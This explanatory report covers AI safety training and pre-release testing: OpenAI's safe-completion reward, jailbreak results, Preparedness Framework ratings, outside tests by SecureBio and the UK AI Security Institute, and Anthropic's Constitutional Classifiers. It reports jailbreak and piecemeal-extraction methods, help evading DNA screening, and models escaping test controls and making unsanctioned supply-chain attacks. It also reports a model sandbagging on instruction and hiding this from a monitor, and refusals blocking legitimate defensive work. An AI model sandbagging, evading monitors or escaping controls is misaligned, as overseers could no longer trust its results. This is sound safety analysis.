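The third answer scores well above the other two, so training makes answers like it more common. A reward for correct refusals would never have favoured the third answer. It would have favoured the first if someone had labelled the prompt harmless and the second if they had labelled it harmful.

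Multiplying the helpfulness score (h) by the safety score (s) matters most for the worst answers. An extremely helpful recipe for a weapon, with h = 1 and s = 0, gets a reward of 0. If OpenAI had averaged the two scores, the reward would have been 0.5.

The formula can still reward violations of the policy, however. If the safety grader considered the full specifications a minor violation and gave them 0.7, their reward would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This is slightly more than the careful answer gets, so training would push the model towards the violation. In general, extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy. The formula achieves that only if the safety score falls steeply as soon as an answer violates the policy.

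Anthropic also moved in this direction. Yuan and colleagues note that its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet described a preference for answers that complied with policy and were more helpful, though without an explicit combined score like OpenAI's.

### What changed in the experiments

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had a setup like o4-mini's and differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), were real products, but they also differed in data, design and general ability.

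The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT conversations, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but this is weaker evidence for the method because GPT-5 might have been safer for other reasons. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the safe-completion model in the controlled comparison was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one, though the team thinks the extra failures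 were probably minor.

In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The rating scale explains much of the larger gain. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and concrete alternatives score 3, so a model can gain a point or two without giving a malicious user anything they asked for. The gain still matters to people the system has misjudged, and the team says its intent classification tended to label dual-use prompts as malicious.

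The team also measured how much harm the unsafe answers could do. Another AI grader, working without OpenAI's policy, rated them by the severity and likelihood of harm. Unsafe answers from the safe-completion models were generally milder, and the difference was large on a set of 620 prompts related to biological risk. There, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the proportional drop in such answers was even larger when measured across all its responses. On the same prompts, the controlled pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

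One would expect this from the training. When a model that has learned only to comply or refuse misjudges a harmful request, it answers it in full, whereas a model that has learned to leave out operational detail may still leave out some of it.

Finally, OpenAI had outside reviewers compare the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer.

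| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answer judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the model trained with safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. Reviewers still considered about one in ten of the safe-completion models' answers unsafe.

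### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

By September 2026 OpenAI was using the safe completion rate as its main measure of how a model handles difficult requests. An answer counts as safe if neither its text nor any action the model takes breaks the company's policies. Refusals therefore count as safe too, so the rate means little without a separate measure of unnecessary refusals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with two predecessors, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the models without classifiers or other system-level safeguards. On hard cases taken from real use, Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. The table gives detailed results for biology and jailbreaks, and higher figures are better.

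| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe risk: safe answers | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Biology, dual-use: safe answers | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Biology, benign: no unnecessary refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Jailbreaks, high-risk biology: resisted | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Jailbreaks, severe biology: resisted | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Jailbreaks, moderate violence: resisted | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
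| Jailbreaks, severe violence: resisted | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Jailbreaks, cybersecurity: resisted | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra gave about a third as many unsafe answers to dual-use biology questions as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it refused 2.2% of benign biology questions, twice the previous rate. OpenAI reports that, across harmless requests in general, Astra refused less often and gave fewer judgemental warnings. Its cybersecurity results were also mixed. Its average safety score fell from 0.983 to 0.970 in ordinary conversations and rose from 0.985 to 0.997 in the more realistic of two kinds of simulated task where the model takes actions.

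Part of the large gap in jailbreak scores between Astra and OpenAI's earlier models comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat the earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. Astra's scores are more informative, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI attributes Astra's scores to training against attacks, not to the safe-completion reward.

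A model that scores well on single attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also tests its models against attackers that hold a conversation and adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. Astra improved on its predecessors in this test as well. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, also did better than earlier models, but OpenAI cautions that this may be partly because it refused more requests of every kind.

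OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary, which the company can switch on for users it considers high-risk. In cybersecurity, Astra then refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally help with. In biology, 97.7% of its answers were safe by the stricter standard. OpenAI also sets different limits for users it believes are under 18. The user's identity and intentions have thus regained some of the importance they lost in 2025, but OpenAI now infers them from an account's behaviour as well as the wording of a single prompt.

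OpenAI's next release lost some of this protection. In the November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI reported that resistance to jailbreaks had declined and that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for reporting the decline plainly and described the decline as partly mitigated. Developers have to repeat jailbreak tests when they change a model, even if the previous version passed them.

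### Blind spots in the graders

The safe-completion reward depends on graders that are themselves AI models. If the safety grader wrongly gives a dangerous answer a score of 1, the reward equals the helpfulness score alone, and training pushes the model to make that answer as complete and practical as possible. Because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, an occasional grading error can lead the model to give such answers regularly.

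A test that uses a similar grader may miss the same problem. This is a concern with the August 2025 results because a reasoning model produced most of the safety scores. Undetected errors are most likely in specialised subjects. For example, a grader that can't identify why one step of a laboratory procedure is difficult will not detect that an answer has solved the difficulty.

Yuan and colleagues' human evaluation partly addresses this objection. The reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy, so they could object to answers that it wrongly allowed, and they still preferred safe completions. But OpenAI recruited them for their record on general knowledge work, and they could probably recognise advice on shoplifting more reliably than a subtle hint about growing a virus. The grader that rated severity also worked without the policy, which protects against gaps in the policy but not against gaps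 in a model's knowledge.

OpenAI later trained Astra's responses in biology separately from the classifiers that screen them, so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same requests. It also employed outside teams to look for jailbreaks. Outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer has missed, as SecureBio did when it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither measure corrects the reward itself. To do that, a developer would need subject experts to check a sample of the answers that the safety grader rated as perfectly safe, especially those that also scored highest for helpfulness.

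### Combining partial answers

The reward scores each answer separately, but an attacker can combine information from several. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question withheld the figures, then offered a circuit model without numbers and told the user which values to request from the manufacturer. A user who accepted both suggestions could work out much of what the model had declined to calculate, which a bare refusal would not have helped them do.

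This is probably acceptable for fireworks, since the legitimate route includes the manufacturer's data and a licensed technician. It is more worrying in biology and cybersecurity. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one but still helped the user evade DNA order screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) points out that the same help could work for the dangerous sequence.

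The policy limits the damage somewhat. If every answer leaves out quantities, troubleshooting and exact procedures, an attacker who combines a hundred answers gets only a good overview, which a library could also have provided. The defence fails when each question looks so ordinary that the model answers it in full. OpenAI accepts that this can happen, and its analysis of cybersecurity threats includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

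OpenAI's main remedies operate outside the model's training. One system-level safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations, and OpenAI says that for Astra it improved how its safeguards handle such context. Astra did considerably better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, which used long conversations where typically no single message revealed the user's intentions. The company can also restrict or suspend an account that repeatedly seeks pieces of the same harmful project. Its task is harder when an attacker takes some of the questions to another company's model.

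An application builder, such as a hospital that sends all its users' questions through one account, can attach an identifier for each user, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. OpenAI can then connect one user's questions and act against that user without cutting off the whole hospital.

A developer can also give attackers less material to combine. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's refusal of a harmful request instead of replacing it with a partial answer, and steers the model towards explaining the refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. This gives an attacker less than a safe completion would, but it also gives less help to legitimate users, such as a technician whose fireworks display won't light.

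## Testing before release: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

After training a model to answer safely, a developer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. OpenAI makes that decision under its Preparedness Framework, which sets required safeguards for each of two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, after an outside tester found a fault that the product's other safeguards were hiding.

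### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three areas where it thinks AI could contribute to harm on that scale. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat. The table summarises the April 2025 definitions.

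| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, creates a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
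| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires OpenAI to secure the model's weights and to have strong safeguards against misuse before release. Before staff use a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model acting contrary to the company's intentions. A High rating in self-improvement requires OpenAI only to secure the weights.

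At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

For its High capability threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools people had in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the gradual build-up of risk that Bengio and colleagues warned about. However, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a single such release could lower OpenAI's standard too.

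The framework also leaves much to judgement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this requirement would be right at any level of danger, so it does little to define what High requires. People inside OpenAI decide what is sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) has since published a document that connects these practices to its legal duties in California and the European Union.

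### How test scores became a biology rating

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra show how the company turns scores into a rating. OpenAI first concluded that a main obstacle for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment has failed. It then gave the model four tests of that skill and compared its scores with human experts'. For three of the tests, the threshold was roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts exceeded. For the fourth, which tested unwritten laboratory knowledge, the threshold was based on the experts' most common answers.

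| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. OpenAI uses this as a cautious upper estimate. In the test of unwritten knowledge, it moved Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. Three of the four scores were then above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated the model as High. It called this a precaution, because two of the tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

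For the Critical tests, OpenAI kept one older test and replaced two others with three new ones that use unpublished laboratory data. In one of the new tests, the model had to predict which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals. Astra scored 0.42, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Astra also stayed below the threshold on each of the other three tests. But OpenAI acknowledged that the thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them.

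Ordinary mistakes in a test can matter as much as the threshold. In one of the tests OpenAI retired, the model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a setting in the test environment had a name containing "single_true".

### GPT-6 Astra's pause and release

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra before it had finished rating the model. In July 2026, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. In response, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that new test results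 meant it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company responded to that possibility. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. It required its strictest isolation for all work involving Astra, and many experiments stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

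OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September.

This was less than the complete halt that the framework seems to require. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and for 25 days it treated the Critical rating as a possibility. When it confirmed the rating, it also announced that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the instruction to halt no longer applied. The delay and the extra security were expensive. But the episode shows that a company can meet such a rule by confirming the rating and declaring its safeguards sufficient at the same time. The rule would be stricter if a suspected Critical capability were enough to trigger it.

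#### Evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI did not fully trust the result, because the model's training data might have included descriptions of the flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws during the test that nobody had reported.

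OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra real software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a well-protected operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

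The outside evidence was more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", of which one browser and one operating system are a small sample. OpenAI's decision was still sensible, because rating this model too low could have given criminals working attacks on common software, which would have been worse than the lost time and frustrated customers that result from rating a model too high.

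#### Limited access to the strongest cyber functions

OpenAI released Astra to the public but initially limited its use for advanced security work to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted people and organisations that defend computer systems. Individual members have to turn on extra account security, which makes it harder for a thief to use their access.

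With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders need demonstration attacks to tell which flaws are urgent, but a criminal could use the same code. Daybreak Blue keeps some limits, and Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced and often riskier cyber work.

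The restrictions also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task sent by another company's software stops. A hospital that builds a chatbot on Astra would have to design it to handle these interruptions.

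### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio, the non-profit that had earlier tested gpt-oss, several variants of the model with different levels of safeguards. The most permissive was a "railfree" variant. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes such a model as having no classifiers or other system-level safeguards and no trained tendency to refuse. Another variant kept its refusal training but had no biological classifiers. Three more had the full set of safeguards planned for customers.

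SecureBio needed the railfree variants partly because refusals make it hard to measure what a model knows. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, while OpenAI counts them as correct. On virology questions written by SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% by SecureBio's method and 63.1% by OpenAI's. Both methods require guessing how the model would have answered the questions it refused, which is unnecessary with a railfree model.

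GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities differed little from GPT-6 Astra's. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the typical expert, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra in molecular biology. Another test, Advanced Screening Evasion, measures whether an AI agent can get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%.

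SecureBio gave the same task to the variant that had refusal training but no classifiers. This variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models in this condition had refused every request.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Refusal training | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | No | Off | 0% |
| Early variant without classifiers | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
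| Updated variant without classifiers | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Production variants | Yes | On | 100% |

SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new variant without classifiers refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release.

#### Why a test of the finished product would have missed the fault

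The production variants, which customers would use, refused every request both before and after OpenAI's correction, because the classifiers blocked what the model would otherwise have answered. Someone testing only these variants would have recorded a perfect score each time, but that score would show only that at least one safeguard worked, not how many did.

The missing protection would have mattered as soon as the classifiers failed. If an attacker had disguised requests in a way that got past the classifiers but did not change how the model itself responded, the early variant would have complied with about 98% of them and the updated one with none, at least on this task. A developer may also switch some classifiers off for approved researchers. SecureBio gives both possibilities as reasons to keep refusals in the model itself.

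An application builder, such as a hospital's software team, usually cannot run this kind of test because it cannot turn off the developer's classifiers. It can see that a request has failed, but not what the model would have done without the classifiers. It depends on the developer to test each safeguard separately, or to let someone else do it, and to publish the results.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, which is reassuring but also a reason for some caution. A developer can fix a model's responses to one kind of request in a week without fixing its responses to others that fail for the same reason. SecureBio confirmed the correction with the same test that had revealed the problem, but related tasks that OpenAI had not seen would have been a stronger check. It would also help to know why the refusals present in GPT-6 Astra later disappeared, because a developer that does not know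 how it lost a safeguard may lose it again in the next version.

### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network

SecureBio examined whether safeguards worked, while the UK government's AI Security Institute examined what the models could do without them. The institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency.

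The hardest test, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it and expected it to last for some time, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Designers of such tests often leave a deliberate way in for the attacker to find, but they left none here, so the models had to find weaknesses the designers had not intended.

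The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power.

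The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. In a real company, staff might notice an intruder during those five hours and disconnect the affected machines. The result therefore does not mean that a customer could use the public version to break into a company's network.

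Twelve successes out of twelve is also less conclusive than it sounds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty. More importantly, all the attempts were on the same network, so they show that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy but not how many other networks it could beat.

Even so, the large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on this test is hard to dismiss. Attempts also cost little, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could afford many. The results add to the evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating, because Zero Energy required the models to plan and carry out a whole attack on a well-protected network. Irregular had also tested whole attacks, and GPT-6 Astra's average success rate in those tests was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber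 test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Tests like these can themselves cause damage. During 2026, models from several leading developers escaped the controls around their tests, and some got into outside organisations' systems. The AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during one of its routine cyber tests. In October the institute described the changes it had made to the security of its evaluations and the work it still had to do.

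### The limits of outside testing

Outside testers are useful partly because they test for things the developer did not. OpenAI had tested whether Astra would attack surrounding computer systems when it could not solve a difficult security exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, the AI Security Institute published results from a different simulation, in which Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Both findings can be true, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of misconduct but not another.

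The testers have little time, however. SecureBio had four days to produce its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 days in all. The AI Security Institute had hoped to examine how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions, but could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. It warned that the short testing period limited the depth of its analysis. Four days were enough to find a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that longer access would be worth the delay. Testers also need time after a correction to look for similar faults, which is difficult when the release date is already fixed.

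OpenAI can also overrule or ignore outside testers' findings. SecureBio chose its own methods, but OpenAI decided which variants to provide and when, what score would count as dangerous, and whether to release the model. Changes inside the company therefore matter to anyone relying on OpenAI's ratings. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

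A developer has good reasons to set thresholds itself. It knows the model best, and public thresholds would be useless if nobody could revise them as tests became too easy. Outsiders can partly compensate for the conflict of interest if the developer publishes its thresholds before testing and explains later changes. Otherwise, they cannot easily tell whether a low rating reflects a safe model or a threshold chosen to suit the developer. Ratings can also change quickly for good reason. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement. By November, it had placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

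Models increasingly recognise tests, which is the hardest problem. OpenAI reran more than 50,000 of its employees' coding tasks with different models and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 8.83% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude any suspicion that a model does not write down.

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably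 detect a model that sandbagged in secret. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not whether it tends to do so without instruction.

Sandbagging matters mainly for scores that fall below a threshold, such as Astra's in the Critical biology tests. It does not cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should use testing methods that overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Choosing that limit is difficult when the only evidence comes from a model that may be sandbagging. Testers can train a copy of the model to perform as well as it can, or compare the model's test results with its performance in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

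## Screening requests and restricting access: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer that hosts a model can offer the same weights to different customers under different rules. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released one new model as two products. The public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that screen requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects. A small group of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later the US government restricted both products because of a reported jailbreak, and Fable 5 stayed offline until July.

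### One model, two products

The model was too good at hacking for Anthropic to offer it to everyone unscreened. In one test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks on a test version that lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Without safeguards, it succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable public model.

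Anthropic was also worried about biology. In one exercise, six teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that the model made up for a good deal of the expertise the general biologists lacked.

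Anthropic had limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that about 200 organisations had access to it. They could now upgrade to Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so a laboratory that passes a check on its biology work would not also receive hacking tools. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions follow the same principle.

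Vetting and screening do not protect the model's weights. According to the system card, a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Fable 5's screening developed from a method that Anthropic published in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions in a row and cannot check whether they are right, so a jailbreak that works on one question in five would be of little use.

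The method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allowed explaining the properties of household chemicals but blocked explaining how to purify restricted ones. A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for each category. The team translated and paraphrased these examples, disguised some of them with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. It also added harmless material from contractors to teach the classifiers what not to block. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

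The team trained two classifiers on this material. One read the user's input and also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a coded answer would look innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. The other read the model's output as it appeared, so users could still watch an answer arrive word by word. After every token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold.

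Training the output classifier meant minimising a total error, L:

L = λN + C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T

T is the number of tokens in the answer. Each C is the error in the classifier's estimate at one point in the text, measured against the correct label for the whole answer. Because errors at the first few tokens count too, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. N is the classifier's error in predicting the text itself. It is weighted by λ and helps keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely. The team got better results when it used the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one, which also means that a harmless later passage cannot undo a decision to stop.

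Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but a programming error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged its answer, which even a perfect classifier would not have prevented.

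The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then trained a more permissive version and tested it with automated attacks. This version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were made on the prototype, though people often quote them together with the later version's 0.38-point increase.

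### How Fable 5 screens a request

Running a large classifier on every request takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's later designs work in stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) developed probes that read a model's internal activity, classifiers that evaluate a request and its answer together, and two-stage combinations.

Fable 5's screening has two stages. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe, a small program trained to spot patterns in these numbers, checks all traffic. This takes little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. When the probe flags an exchange, the system passes it to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the exchange.

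To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from automated attackers over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these would let a criminal misuse the model on a large scale.

The handling of a blocked request depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their software directly to the model get a refusal and a category explaining it, unless they have turned on automatic fallback. A hospital with a chatbot on Fable 5 would probably want the fallback, since a weaker model's answer helps a patient more than an error message does. The hospital would then have to test its chatbot with both models.

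The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of leading AI models. At first, users could not see when the safeguard on AI development was triggered. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that this had been "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests about AI development now also go to an Opus model. Hidden safeguards are a particular problem for application builders, who may spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

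The classifiers can take many turns to flag a task. When Anthropic ran a browser-hacking test without trying to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The early turns of such a task may consist mostly of reading code, but if the flag comes late, the user keeps whatever the model has already produced.

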